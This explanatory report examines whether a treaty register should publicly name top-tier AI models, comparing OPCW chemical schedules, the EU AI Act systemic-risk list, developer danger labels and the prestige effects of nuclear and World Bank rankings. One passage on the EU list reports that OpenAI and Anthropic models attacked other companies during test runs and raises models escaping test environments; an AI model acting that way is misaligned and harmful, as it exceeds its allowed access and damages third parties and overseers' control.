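# Public registers of top-tier AI models: prestige, race pressure and the case for disclosure

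## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention publish, and what would an AI register publish?

A public register of top-tier AI models would name the individual AI systems that a regulator or treaty body has placed in its highest classes, the companies that built them, and the states with jurisdiction over those companies. A model is a trained AI system, such as the ones behind commercial chatbots, and a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. The register is part of a larger idea, an international AI treaty that would sort models into capability tiers based on what they can do. Each tier would have its own duties for developers and their governments.

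Governments already sort dangerous chemicals in roughly this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 member states, bans chemical weapons and puts certain toxic chemicals and their ingredients on three lists called schedules. A state's duties for a chemical depend on which schedule it is on. The Convention is a precedent for only part of what publishing the top tiers of AI would involve. Anybody can read the schedules, which name substances, but much tighter rules cover information about which states and plants hold them.

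### The three schedules and their duties

The *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the Convention, gives the sorting criteria before the lists. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have been developed, produced, stockpiled or used as weapons, or that carry a high risk for another reason, such as having a structure close to that of a listed agent or being the last ingredient needed to make one. They must also have little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and precursors (the ingredients used to make an agent) that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that may have served as weapons but that industry may make in bulk. There is no numerical cut-off, so member states weigh these considerations against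 each other, including the danger a chemical poses and the amount of lawful business that depends on it.

States have the heaviest duties for Schedule 1 chemicals. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state may work with declarable amounts of these chemicals at one small-scale facility, another facility for protective purposes, and one or more for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. It must declare a new facility at least 180 days before operations begin, giving the location and a detailed technical description, and it must conclude an agreement with the OPCW about the facility before operations begin. Every year it reports what the facility did in the past year and what it will do in the next. States also declare their plants for Schedules 2 and 3, but inspectors may visit only those above a set threshold.

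The OPCW's annual report for 2008 (OPCW, 2009) shows how steeply the effort falls from one schedule to the next. The figures are old, but their proportions make the design clear.

| | Kind of chemical | Facilities declared, end of 2008 | Inspected during 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Agents such as sarin and VX, with little or no permitted use | 27, in 22 states | 11 (41% of those open to inspection) |
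| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors without large commercial production | 462, in 37 states | 42 (25%) |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry may make in bulk | 478, in 34 states | 29 (7%) |

Trade rules also loosen from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. Members must give advance notice before transferring any Schedule 1 chemical to one another, and they may not export Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to states outside the Convention. They do export Schedule 3 chemicals to those states, and they report these exports to the OPCW. In 2007, twelve members sent 3,128 tonnes to seven states outside the Convention, nearly half of it thionyl chloride, an industrial chemical.

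Anyone can read all of this. The OPCW's *Science for Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019) is an annotated edition for readers without a background in chemistry, and it includes a chapter on how to read a molecular structure. Some entries cover every possible combination of certain chemical groups, so a new compound can fall under a schedule as soon as a chemist makes it. *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024), a page from India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), describes an OPCW catalogue of 2,236 scheduled chemicals that member states declared between 1997 and the end of 2023. The catalogue is indexed by schedule, entry and registry number, but not by state. A reader can learn from it that some state has declared a given compound.

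The schedules are also narrower than the ban. They identify chemicals for verification and, according to the annex, "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The ban covers any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, which specialists call the general-purpose criterion. Kelle, in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, stresses the limits of implementing so general a ban through lists. The schedules stayed unchanged from 1997 until June 2020, when the addition of the Novichok nerve agents took effect. An AI treaty would need a similar general rule, because a developer could train a dangerous model that meets none of the published criteria.

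### What states declare, and who may read it

A declaration is a formal report from a state to the treaty body (in an AI treaty, a company might file one with its regulator). Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, a declaration is confidential if the state that filed it marks it confidential, or if the OPCW's Director-General judges that a leak could harm that state or the working of the treaty.

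The annex bars the OPCW from publishing anything it obtains while carrying out the Convention, confidential or not, with three exceptions. It may publish general information on implementation, following decisions of the Conference, which includes all member states, or the smaller Executive Council. It may release any information with the express consent of the state concerned. It may release classified information through procedures approved by the Conference, but only as needed to carry out the Convention. Staff must also, as far as possible, handle data in a form that does not directly identify the plant it concerns.

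The detailed confidentiality rules date from 1997. The current version of the *Policy on Confidentiality* (OPCW, 2017) classes information as Restricted if a leak would be prejudicial, Protected if it could do substantial damage, and Highly Protected if it would do serious damage. Yearly declarations appear among the examples for all three, because the state that files a declaration picks its class. The class lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a term, and nobody may change it without that state's written consent.

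A low confidentiality classification, or none, does not by itself permit the OPCW to publish information. On his own authority, the Director-General may release only general information that does not relate to a particular state, facts about the organisation, and unclassified information on a state that has requested or agreed to its release. Anything else goes to the Council or the Conference. Those two bodies can decide to pass confidential information outside the OPCW, but the policy envisages narrow cases, such as a referral to the UN Security Council, and the Director-General must still obtain the written consent of the state concerned when he drafts the proposal. A state therefore has something close to a veto over publication, though it may not use this to hide a breach or escape its obligations.

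The annex requires the OPCW to routinely give every member government the initial and annual declarations, whatever their classification, because each government needs the data to satisfy itself that the others comply. Outsiders can be denied the declarations, but rivals inside the treaty can read them. For AI, this seriously limits what confidentiality could achieve, because the government most likely to speed up its AI work on learning of a competitor's lead might well be a member.

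Members get most of their assurance from these shared files and from on-site inspections, and little from publicity. After the last declared stockpiles were destroyed, the toxicologist Alastair Hay told Chemistry World that inspection of the chemical industry is "our major reassurance that countries are not making chemical weapons".

The OPCW still publishes a good deal. Its annual report on 2008 gives each country's progress in destroying its chemical weapons (30% of the most dangerous category for Russia, 57% for the United States) and has annexes that list Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants by state. The *Summary of Verification Activities in 2008* (2010) names the six states that hosted half of that year's industry inspections: China, France, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. It also lists Russian and American destruction plants by name. The annual report gives less detail on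 Schedule 1 facilities. It prints the total, 27 facilities in 22 states, but has no annex that breaks them down by country, as it does for the other two schedules.

### "A State Party"

One possessor of chemical weapons even kept its name out of the OPCW's reports. By the end of 2008, six members had declared such weapons, totalling about 71,000 tonnes of agents and precursors. The reports name Albania, India, Libya, Russia and the United States, but refer to the sixth throughout as "A State Party". According to a footnote, the state had asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected information, the top class of confidentiality. The footnote gives no reason. Inspectors verified the state's destruction work as they did for the other five, and it finished on 10 July 2008, more than five months ahead of its extended deadline. In a statement to the Executive Council, carried by Scoop,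 a delegate said it had done so "quietly and without the public recognition it rightly deserves".

Sources outside those reports identify the state as South Korea. NZ Herald described the unnamed third country to finish destruction as "believed to be South Korea". IDSA (2021), an Indian defence institute, lists South Korea among eight declared possessors. Forman and Kelle (2022) count it with Russia and the United States as the three possessor states of the Asia-Pacific region. Their account carries some weight because Kelle was a senior policy officer at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019 and Forman had been secretary of its Scientific Advisory Board. None of this is official confirmation. At an OPCW workshop in Seoul in October 2023, a South Korean foreign ministry official praised the elimination of all declared stockpiles, completed on 7 July that year (OPCW 2023), but the passage concerns the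 world's stockpiles and doesn't establish whether South Korea had one.

The identification does at least fit the OPCW's own figures. Take the eight possessors on the IDSA list, strike out the five that the OPCW named in 2008, and strike out Iraq and Syria, which had not yet joined the Convention. South Korea is left. (This is a test of consistency and no independent proof, since the list of eight already contains the answer.)

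A treaty body can verify what a member does without telling the public who the member is. But it is hard to stay anonymous in a group of six, and a top tier of AI models might have even fewer entries, from companies that publicize their products.

### From substances to models

Here, a schedule means a published list of the categories and criteria that a treaty controls, without the names of those who hold the listed items. A register means a list of the particular models that a regulator has placed in a tier, with their developers or states. The Convention publishes its schedules. Its nearest equivalent to a register is the declarations held by the OPCW, which are closed to the public unless the state concerned agrees.

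Naming a model in a register would reveal more than listing a chemical does. Sarin's place in Schedule 1 doesn't show which country is best at making it. A model usually has one developer, so naming it in the top tier shows that a particular company, in a particular country, has reached that level. Leaving out a rival's model suggests that the rival has not. Models with open weights, whose files anyone can download and run, are a partial exception because many people hold them after release, much as many firms can hold the same compound. Even so, the entry would still identify the developer.

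The Convention is therefore a good precedent for publishing tier criteria. It offers less support for publishing who has reached a tier. At most, it is a precedent for naming possessors with their consent, and under that rule five possessors are named and a sixth is not. Even this precedent may not apply well to AI. The possessors had promised to destroy their weapons, so the OPCW reports recorded progress towards disarmament. Schedule 1 chemicals also have hardly any permitted use, whereas the top AI tier would probably contain developers' most useful products, which they would want to keep and sell. A government with good reason to hide an old stock of nerve agent might therefore still boast about a leading model.

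An AI treaty would also have more choices than a full register or none. It could disclose at any of four levels.

| Level | What a reader would learn | Nearest practice under the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Which abilities put a model in each tier, for instance real help to a novice in making a nerve agent | The schedules and their guidelines, fully public |
| Numbers | How many models stand in each tier | Totals such as the 27 Schedule 1 facilities, public |
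| Names | Which models, companies and states have reached a tier | Names of possessor states, public only with the consent of the state concerned |
| Test evidence | The tests, scores and findings behind each placing | Inspection reports and sample analyses, typically Protected or Highly Protected |

The levels are not fully separate in practice. If the regulator announced that the number of top-tier models had risen from two to three the week after a large product launch, most readers could name the new model. The fourth level already exists in part for AI without any treaty, because developers issue system cards, which report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. The third has a legal basis in one jurisdiction, the European Union, whose AI Act provides for a public list of certain highly capable models.

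Most of the argument is about that third level, the names. Critics worry about prestige, because a place in a small top tier could become a positional good, something people value because few others have it, and so a goal. They also worry that a public list could increase race pressure on everyone not yet on it. Race pressure is the incentive to develop faster or with less care because a rival may get there first. Their third worry is information hazard, the harm that true information can do as it spreads, for instance by showing a thief which model is worth stealing. Supporters hope that publishing names would build trust, because outsiders could use them to check whether the regulator applies its rules to every developer alike. They also hope for deterrence, because a state or company has a reason to hold back if it expects others to see it enter a dangerous tier and to respond.

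## Which public listings of highly capable AI models already exist?

Some of the information a treaty register would publish is already public. Developers announce that one of their models has reached a dangerous level, governments collect filings from AI companies, and research groups rank the leading models. The European Union has gone furthest, but by mid-October 2026 there was no clear sign that the European Commission, its executive, had published the list the AI Act provides for.

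### The European list and how a model gets onto it

Article 52(6) of the Act requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" is published and to keep it up to date, while respecting intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets (European Commission, *Article 52*, online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026). The paragraph sets no deadline and doesn't require test scores, reasons for a classification or a ranking, so a list of names alone would satisfy it.

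A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into their products. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of computing effort) and it can produce language, or images or video from text. The top class is models with systemic risk. A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training passes 10^25 operations. The Commission may also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, even if the model falls below that threshold. The Commission's answers to common questions mention autonomy and the use of software tools as factors that can decide such a case.

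A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Commission also expects developers to estimate training compute before a large training run begins, so it can learn of a model well before customers do. If it listed every model on notification, it would reveal unfinished products to rivals. Article 52 doesn't specify when a notified model must be listed, and a developer could plausibly claim that an unannounced training run is a trade secret.

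According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can contest the classification in its notification by arguing that the model lacks the capabilities of the leading models or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end once it tells the developer. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A developer whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

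Safeguards generally don't help a developer argue for taking a model off the list. The Commission holds that protective measures may make a systemic risk acceptable but do not remove it, so a well-guarded model stays in the class. The list therefore records capability rather than poor management. The most direct way off it is to argue that one's model is behind the competition, so a company courting customers and investors may prefer to stay on.

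### What the list would miss

Entries would not match products one to one. The Commission treats every version a developer derives from the same large pre-training run (the first and usually longest stage of training) as one model, even if the developer sells the versions under different names. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable through later training without adding an entry, while another firm's new pre-training run would add one even if the resulting model was unremarkable. The Commission concedes that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is a new model.

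Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a biology model that could lower the barriers to making bioweapons, and concludes that the current rules do not seem to allow it to be classified this way. The paper attributes this to ambiguities in the Act and a narrow reading of it in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. A specialised model could therefore be missing from the list even if it were more useful to a weapon-maker than several listed chatbots.

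Lawyers also dispute the test for classification. The Commission treats leading capabilities as enough unless the developer successfully objects. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the Act as also requiring the risk to be significant, specific to those capabilities and liable to spread at scale through products built on the model. This stricter test would produce a shorter list, and a listing would mean that a regulator had found a risk as well as a large amount of computing.

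The threshold may also change. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, released six outside studies on how to classify models, including by capability and by how many people they reach. If the threshold stays at 10^25 while training runs grow, more models will cross it. Being listed would then carry less prestige, but the list would also be less useful to the public for identifying frontier models.

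The largest gap is models that only their developer can use. The Act covers models placed on the EU market. It also covers internal use, at least where that use is essential to a product or service for others in the EU or affects the rights of people there. It excludes models built solely for scientific research and development, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company might therefore run a model stronger than anything on sale, and whether the Act covers it would depend on how the company uses it.

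OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted that their software attacked other companies during test runs. The Commission is investigating both, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. If it does not, the European list might not have to include the models involved in some of the most serious incidents.

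### Has the list appeared?

The Commission does not appear to have named any model under Article 52(6), though the evidence is indirect. Its edition of Article 52 links to guidelines but not to a list. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had to work out for itself whether two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, carried systemic risk, a question that an official list would have answered. It concluded from their size and technical advances that they did (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). A list may still have appeared without attracting notice.

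One possible reason for a delay is that models on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027, so a list issued now could leave out older systems still in wide use. The Commission might also be reluctant to publish names under a threshold it is reviewing.

The European Commission does publish other lists. In August 2025 it named the companies that had signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, according to *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025) from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. A year later it named more than 180 organisations that had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Both lists name organisations that signed voluntarily, and neither shows what their models can do.

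The Commission disclosed less when it began to use its legal powers. On 29 August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the Commission did not identify the recipients of the safety requests, although its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic were named only in later coverage, such as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a German-language report on the requests that followed the test-run attacks. So far the Commission's practice looks a little like that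 of the OPCW, which names possessors of chemical weapons only if they agree.

Europe's closest equivalent to a public file on each model is the training-data summary, which every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. AIAL found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing. Those it found were hard to locate, and most earned a C for transparency. Google covered whole families of models in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral, a French developer, issued separate summaries that also gave the date each model reached the market. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which AIAL found a summary, even though press reports put some Chinese models on a par with American ones. An official register that depended on cooperation might have the same gap. Readers could then take the absence of a Chinese model as evidence that China was behind, when its developer had simply not filed.

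### Who checks what the developers report

Whether a model enters the European class depends first on a figure that its developer calculates by a method it chooses. The AI Office can challenge the figure, and the Commission can designate an unreported model if it learns of one. How well they can do this depends on their access and staff. In March, Bertuzzi (2026), a journalist at the news service MLex, quoted an official who said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that regulators still had no hands-on access to frontier models. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had not reached that stage with Anthropic after four or five meetings about Claude Mythos Preview, which Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had already tested.

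Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and access for its own evaluations, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, nevertheless describes technical dialogue with developers as the tool of first choice. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That may be enough to examine a few frontier models closely, but probably not to test every model above the threshold each time its developer updates it. A model's presence on the European list would therefore show that it had met a legal condition, but not necessarily that a public official had tested it.

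### The developers' own labels

Developers say more about danger than the European list would, because their labels refer to specific kinds of harm. The three best-known labelling schemes come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Developer | Label | What it is meant to mark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The model could make existing routes to severe harm easier |
| OpenAI | Critical | The model could open new routes to severe harm |
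| Anthropic | CB-1 | Serious help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Serious help with novel weapons of greater destructive potential |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards |

In September 2026 OpenAI designated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical in cybersecurity. The announcement gave the model, the company, the field of danger and the level, so it did much of what an entry in a treaty register would do. Anthropic reports its findings on CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, and Google DeepMind reports on its own levels when it releases models.

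The company that builds the model also defines the threshold, chooses the tests and makes the final judgement. Outside bodies sometimes test a model before release, but usually with the developer's permission, and the developer does not have to act on their results. Companies' labels are also not directly comparable. OpenAI's Critical rating for cyber capability has no official equivalent in Anthropic's chemical and biological levels, so if a rival's model lacks a matching label, that does not show that the rival is behind.

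Developers' motives can also make self-awarded labels unreliable. According to the cash.ch report, Virkkunen said that industry warnings about AI wiping out humanity could be part of the marketing, and that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A developer might have reason to exaggerate the danger, because a danger label can suggest technical leadership, or to understate it, because the label can also reduce sales and attract regulators. Without an independent check, readers have trouble telling whether a developer has done either.

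### State filings

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the largest must also publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. These documents appear on the companies' own websites, and the state does not assign models to tiers. Reports of serious safety incidents go to the state's emergency services office, and large developers also send it summaries of risks from models they use internally. Both are exempt from public-records requests, so the state holds some information about unreleased models that the public cannot see.

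New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register with the state. The register lists companies, so even if New York published every name, the public would not learn which of a company's models had reached a given level of capability.

China's national internet regulator has published the names of hundreds of generative AI services filed with the authorities, along with the companies behind them. Providers must pass a security assessment and file if their services could influence public opinion. The requirement applies to services offered to the public, regardless of capability, so a modest customer-service chatbot can appear on the same list as one of China's strongest models, while a powerful model that a laboratory keeps to itself need not appear. The Chinese lists show that a government can name AI models publicly without creating an elite group, but they do this by not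 indicating which models are the most capable.

### Unofficial rankings

Independent groups with no legal powers supply that information. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. ARC Prize, a foundation, scores models on unfamiliar puzzles and games that people can solve without special training.

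All three rankings list model names and scores, so anyone can see who leads and by how much. A legal list with a single class would reveal less, because it would show only who was on it. But the rankings measure general ability, and a model that scores well on puzzles or long software tasks may or may not be able to help someone make a nerve agent. Evaluators can also test only models that are on sale or that developers choose to show them, so a company can keep its best model out of every ranking by not releasing it.

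### What an official register would add

For models already on sale, a register would tell governments and rival laboratories little about who is ahead, since they can read the rankings and system cards and try the products themselves. It would mainly provide a common standard for comparing models. At present OpenAI decides what "Critical" means, and the Commission presumes leading capabilities from the amount of computing used in training. A treaty body that applied the same tests to every developer could establish that two rival firms' models had reached the same level, or confirm a company's claim to have stayed below it. The European experience suggests that this depends more on access and technical staff than on the duty to publish. Without that access and staff, a register would mostly repeat what companies had filed.

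For unreleased models, a register could give the public information that no ranking can, because the most capable system in existence may be one that only its developer uses. An entry could alert outsiders to a dangerous model before an incident did. It would also give competitors their first confirmation that a higher level of capability was within reach, perhaps months before a launch would have. The entries with the most new information for the public are therefore also the most likely to make rivals hurry.

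## Does being named in a top category attract states and companies or deter them?

A regulator would put a model in the top tier to warn that it can do serious harm and that its developer has extra duties. Investors might read the same entry as official confirmation that the company has built one of the world's most capable systems, and both readings would be accurate. Governments and expert bodies have run similar public lists and categories for nuclear weapons, business regulation, banks and supercomputers. Some states and companies worked hard to get in or move up, while others shrank, sued or stopped reporting.

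### How a warning becomes an honour

O'Neill (2006), in *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige*, proposes that a party has prestige when members of a group generally believe it has some desirable quality, and this gives it perceived power in the group. The Institute for Advanced Study essay *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* distinguishes prestige from quality and reputation. A country has quality if it really is accomplished, reputation if others think it is, and prestige if each member of the group also thinks that the other members think so.

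According to O'Neill, that extra step matters most when a party wants support from people who prefer to join whichever side most others are joining. Investors in AI companies are often in that position, because a laboratory that needs several more rounds of funding is a good bet only if other investors will also fund it. An engineer choosing an employer may reason the same way about future colleagues. A private test result can convince one investor that a model is strong, but an investor who sees the result in an official public listing also knows that everyone else has seen it.

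Prestige also needs a clear line between success and failure. For practical purposes, a country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, so everyone can agree on which countries have them. Literacy and democracy improve by degrees, with no obvious point at which a country has succeeded. The Institute for Advanced Study essay reports a search of databases of historical studies, which found examples of countries gaining prestige from overseas colonies, aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines, supersonic airliners and space programmes. Governments spent heavily on such projects even when the practical benefits were low. The search is suggestive, but the essay does not report how many equally clear achievements brought no prestige.

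Unlike possession of a nuclear weapon, AI capability is a matter of degree. Scores rise gradually, and the leading models are often close together, so a tier threshold would put nearly equal models in different official classes. Public rankings already show who leads in more detail than a tier could, but a tier might still confer more prestige because it is easier to state and harder to dispute. That prestige would fade as more models joined the tier.

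Being named in a top category can still bring prestige when the category signals danger. O'Neill gives the symbolism of power as one reason nuclear weapons carry prestige better than social progress does. A finding that a model could help somebody attack a power grid also shows that the model is very good at computing.

Restraint can also bring prestige. O'Neill argues that a party can sometimes demonstrate an ability better by not using it. A country with an advanced nuclear industry and no bomb may look more capable than a poor country with a crude bomb. This works only if the audience already believes in the ability, so a leading AI laboratory might gain prestige by declining to build a top-tier model, while a newcomer would probably just seem to be behind.

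### Why states build the bomb

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) compares three explanations. In the security model, states build nuclear weapons to deter enemies, so one country's bomb prompts its rival to build another. In the domestic-politics model, nuclear scientists, military officers and politicians promote a weapons programme because it serves their own interests, and foreign threats give them an opportunity to do so. In the norms model, states build the bomb as a symbol of what kind of country they are. Sagan compares this to national airlines, which some poor countries set up because their leaders thought a modern state had to have one.

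France is his main case of a state that built the bomb for its standing. The French government started a secret weapons research programme in December 1954, and the defence ministry approved money for a prototype in May 1955. Both steps came before the Suez crisis of 1956, which is usually cited to explain the French bomb as a security measure. In that crisis, American and Soviet pressure forced France to withdraw its troops from Egypt, but Britain had to withdraw too, even though it already had nuclear weapons. West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland faced a comparable Soviet threat and had similar reasons to doubt American protection, yet none of them built a bomb.

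Charles de Gaulle, who became the French leader in 1958, seems to have cared more about France's rank than about military targets. When a military strategist sent him a book on nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle thanked him and replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France. The comparison with France's neighbours is imperfect because West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil. The dates are harder to explain by security concerns, although French leaders could have feared the Soviet Union well before Suez.

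Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and by June 1996 it had given them all up. Public support for keeping them had risen from 18% in May 1992 to as much as 45% in the summer of 1993, and some Western scholars thought that Ukraine needed them against Russia. Sagan argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which most states had joined by then, had changed which acts brought prestige. A new nuclear power in the 1960s joined Britain and France, whereas a nuclear Ukraine would have been grouped with North Korea and Iraq. Many Ukrainian officials argued that giving up the weapons was the better route to international standing.

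The United States and its allies also persuaded Kyiv that keeping the arsenal would have serious economic consequences, and they helped pay for its removal. Sagan thinks the treaty made these threats and offers more credible because many governments were defending the same rule. Keeping the weapons therefore offered Ukraine less prestige and carried higher economic costs, so its decision cannot show how much either factor would have mattered alone.

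Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, compares several countries and concludes that Sagan's alternatives cannot replace the security model. Farago argues that politics and norms play a significant role, but that security considerations shape both. The paper warns Washington not to count on norms or democratic institutions to restrain allies that face growing nuclear threats.

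Secret arsenals are also hard to explain by prestige. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, stored them disassembled in secret, and burned the programme's records before revealing that it had existed. A secret bomb cannot impress the public, but it can still impress a smaller audience. There is evidence that South Africa's nuclear and mining industries first promoted the project as one for peaceful explosives, partly to raise their standing among scientists abroad.

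As Sagan points out, the people who decide to build a bomb have a strong interest in saying that it served national security. Their public statements therefore can't settle the argument, and probably understate the pull of prestige. A reasonable reading of these cases is that prestige seldom drives a programme alone but can tip a decision when the security case is open to dispute. AI developers and their governments would be in a similar position, since they already have commercial and military reasons to build stronger models.

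### India and the "nuclear-weapon state"

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a top category, the nuclear-weapon states, which it defines as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which also hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. The treaty does not describe the category as an honour, and it obliges all members, including these five, to pursue disarmament negotiations. In the meantime, though, the five may keep their weapons, while every other member promises not to acquire any.

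India first tested a nuclear device in May 1974, more than seven years too late to qualify. Sagan uses the test as his strongest example of domestic politics driving a nuclear decision. China had tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, but India's leaders and scientists argued for a decade instead of starting a crash programme. When Prime Minister Indira Gandhi finally approved a test, the defence minister learned of it about ten days before it took place, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Her government was struggling with recession and riots, and its popularity was at a record low.

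In a poll the following month, 91% of literate adults had heard of the test, and 90% of those said they were personally proud of it. Support for Gandhi rose by a third, though the polling institute attributed part of the rise to a national railway strike that her government was breaking in the same weeks. The political reward depended on voters treating the test as an honour, so the domestic-politics and norms explanations overlap here.

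India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998), a record of the Security Council debate, shows how hard other governments tried to deny them any prestige. The Council condemned the tests and recalled that neither country could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Slovenia's delegate called that status "coveted". Sweden's said the tests would not raise either country's standing, and Brazil's said restraint would. The American delegate warned that officially granting the status would undermine the whole non-proliferation system.

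India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had already told parliament that India was now a nuclear-weapon state and that this status was not for others to grant. Being refused the status in law did not lead India to disarm. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most trade in nuclear technology, exempted India from its main restriction on sales to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India thus gained a large practical benefit that it might have expected from legal recognition, without being recognized.

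The older, informal idea of a nuclear club attracted India more than the legal category did. The category could hardly have attracted any country directly, because the cutoff date for qualifying had passed before the treaty opened for signature. But it officially set five countries apart, which gave others a grievance. In the 1998 debate, Gambia's delegate called it unjustifiable to have one set of rules for some states and another for the rest.

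The bomb also seems to have brought less prestige to later entrants. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, argues that North Korea and Pakistan gained no status from their weapons and instead became more worrying to others. An AI treaty could not easily close its top tier with a cutoff date, because developers will keep training new models, so every company and state outside the tier would know that it could still get in.

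### Doing Business: competing for a rank

From 2006 the World Bank ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. It had already collected much of the data for several years, and it published a full ranking because it expected governments to compete. The Bank had no authority over national business rules, and a low rank carried no formal penalty. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) studies how governments responded.

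Heads of government adopted the ranking as a target. In 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials from 26 countries, officials from half of the countries committed to a particular rank. Indonesia's president wanted to climb from 109th to 40th. Russia aimed to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. In 2006, King Abdullah had said he wanted no other Middle Eastern country to have a better investment climate than Saudi Arabia by 2007, and Saudi Arabia to be in the top ten by 2010.

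By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries averaged 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while other countries averaged 1.2 and fell 13. Countries with committees also gained about one place for each reform, nearly double what the others gained, which suggests that they were choosing changes that counted towards the score. Governments that set up committees may have been keener on reform anyway, so the ranking may not account for all of the difference.

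Doshi and colleagues tested whether publication itself mattered by looking for a break in 2006, when the ranking began, in four measures of how hard it was to start a company: the number of procedures, the days required, the cost and the minimum capital. Across 134 countries, and controlling for income, growth, type of government, World Bank loans and the previous year's value, all four measures were lower after the ranking began. When the researchers also controlled for the general downward trend, only the declines in cost (about 5%) and procedures (about 2%) remained, and both were only weakly significant. The Bank had introduced its ratings gradually, which makes a sharp break hard to find, but the measured effect of publishing ranks is still modest.

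In an experiment with a clearer result, researchers asked 150 investment professionals in the United States how likely they would be to recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy, on a scale from 1 to 7. Everyone saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income, taken from India. One group also saw that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another saw that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank.

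| Comparison | Difference in willingness to recommend (points) | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked 30th against ranked 130th | 1.13 | 0.1% |
| No rank against ranked 130th | 0.98 | 0.2% |
| Ranked 30th against no rank | 0.15 | 68% |

A bad rank deterred investors much more than a good rank attracted them. After adjusting for the investors' backgrounds, the gap between no rank and 130th shrinks to 0.59 points and becomes only weakly significant. The experiment measured stated intentions and provided very little information besides the rank, whereas investors making real decisions know much more.

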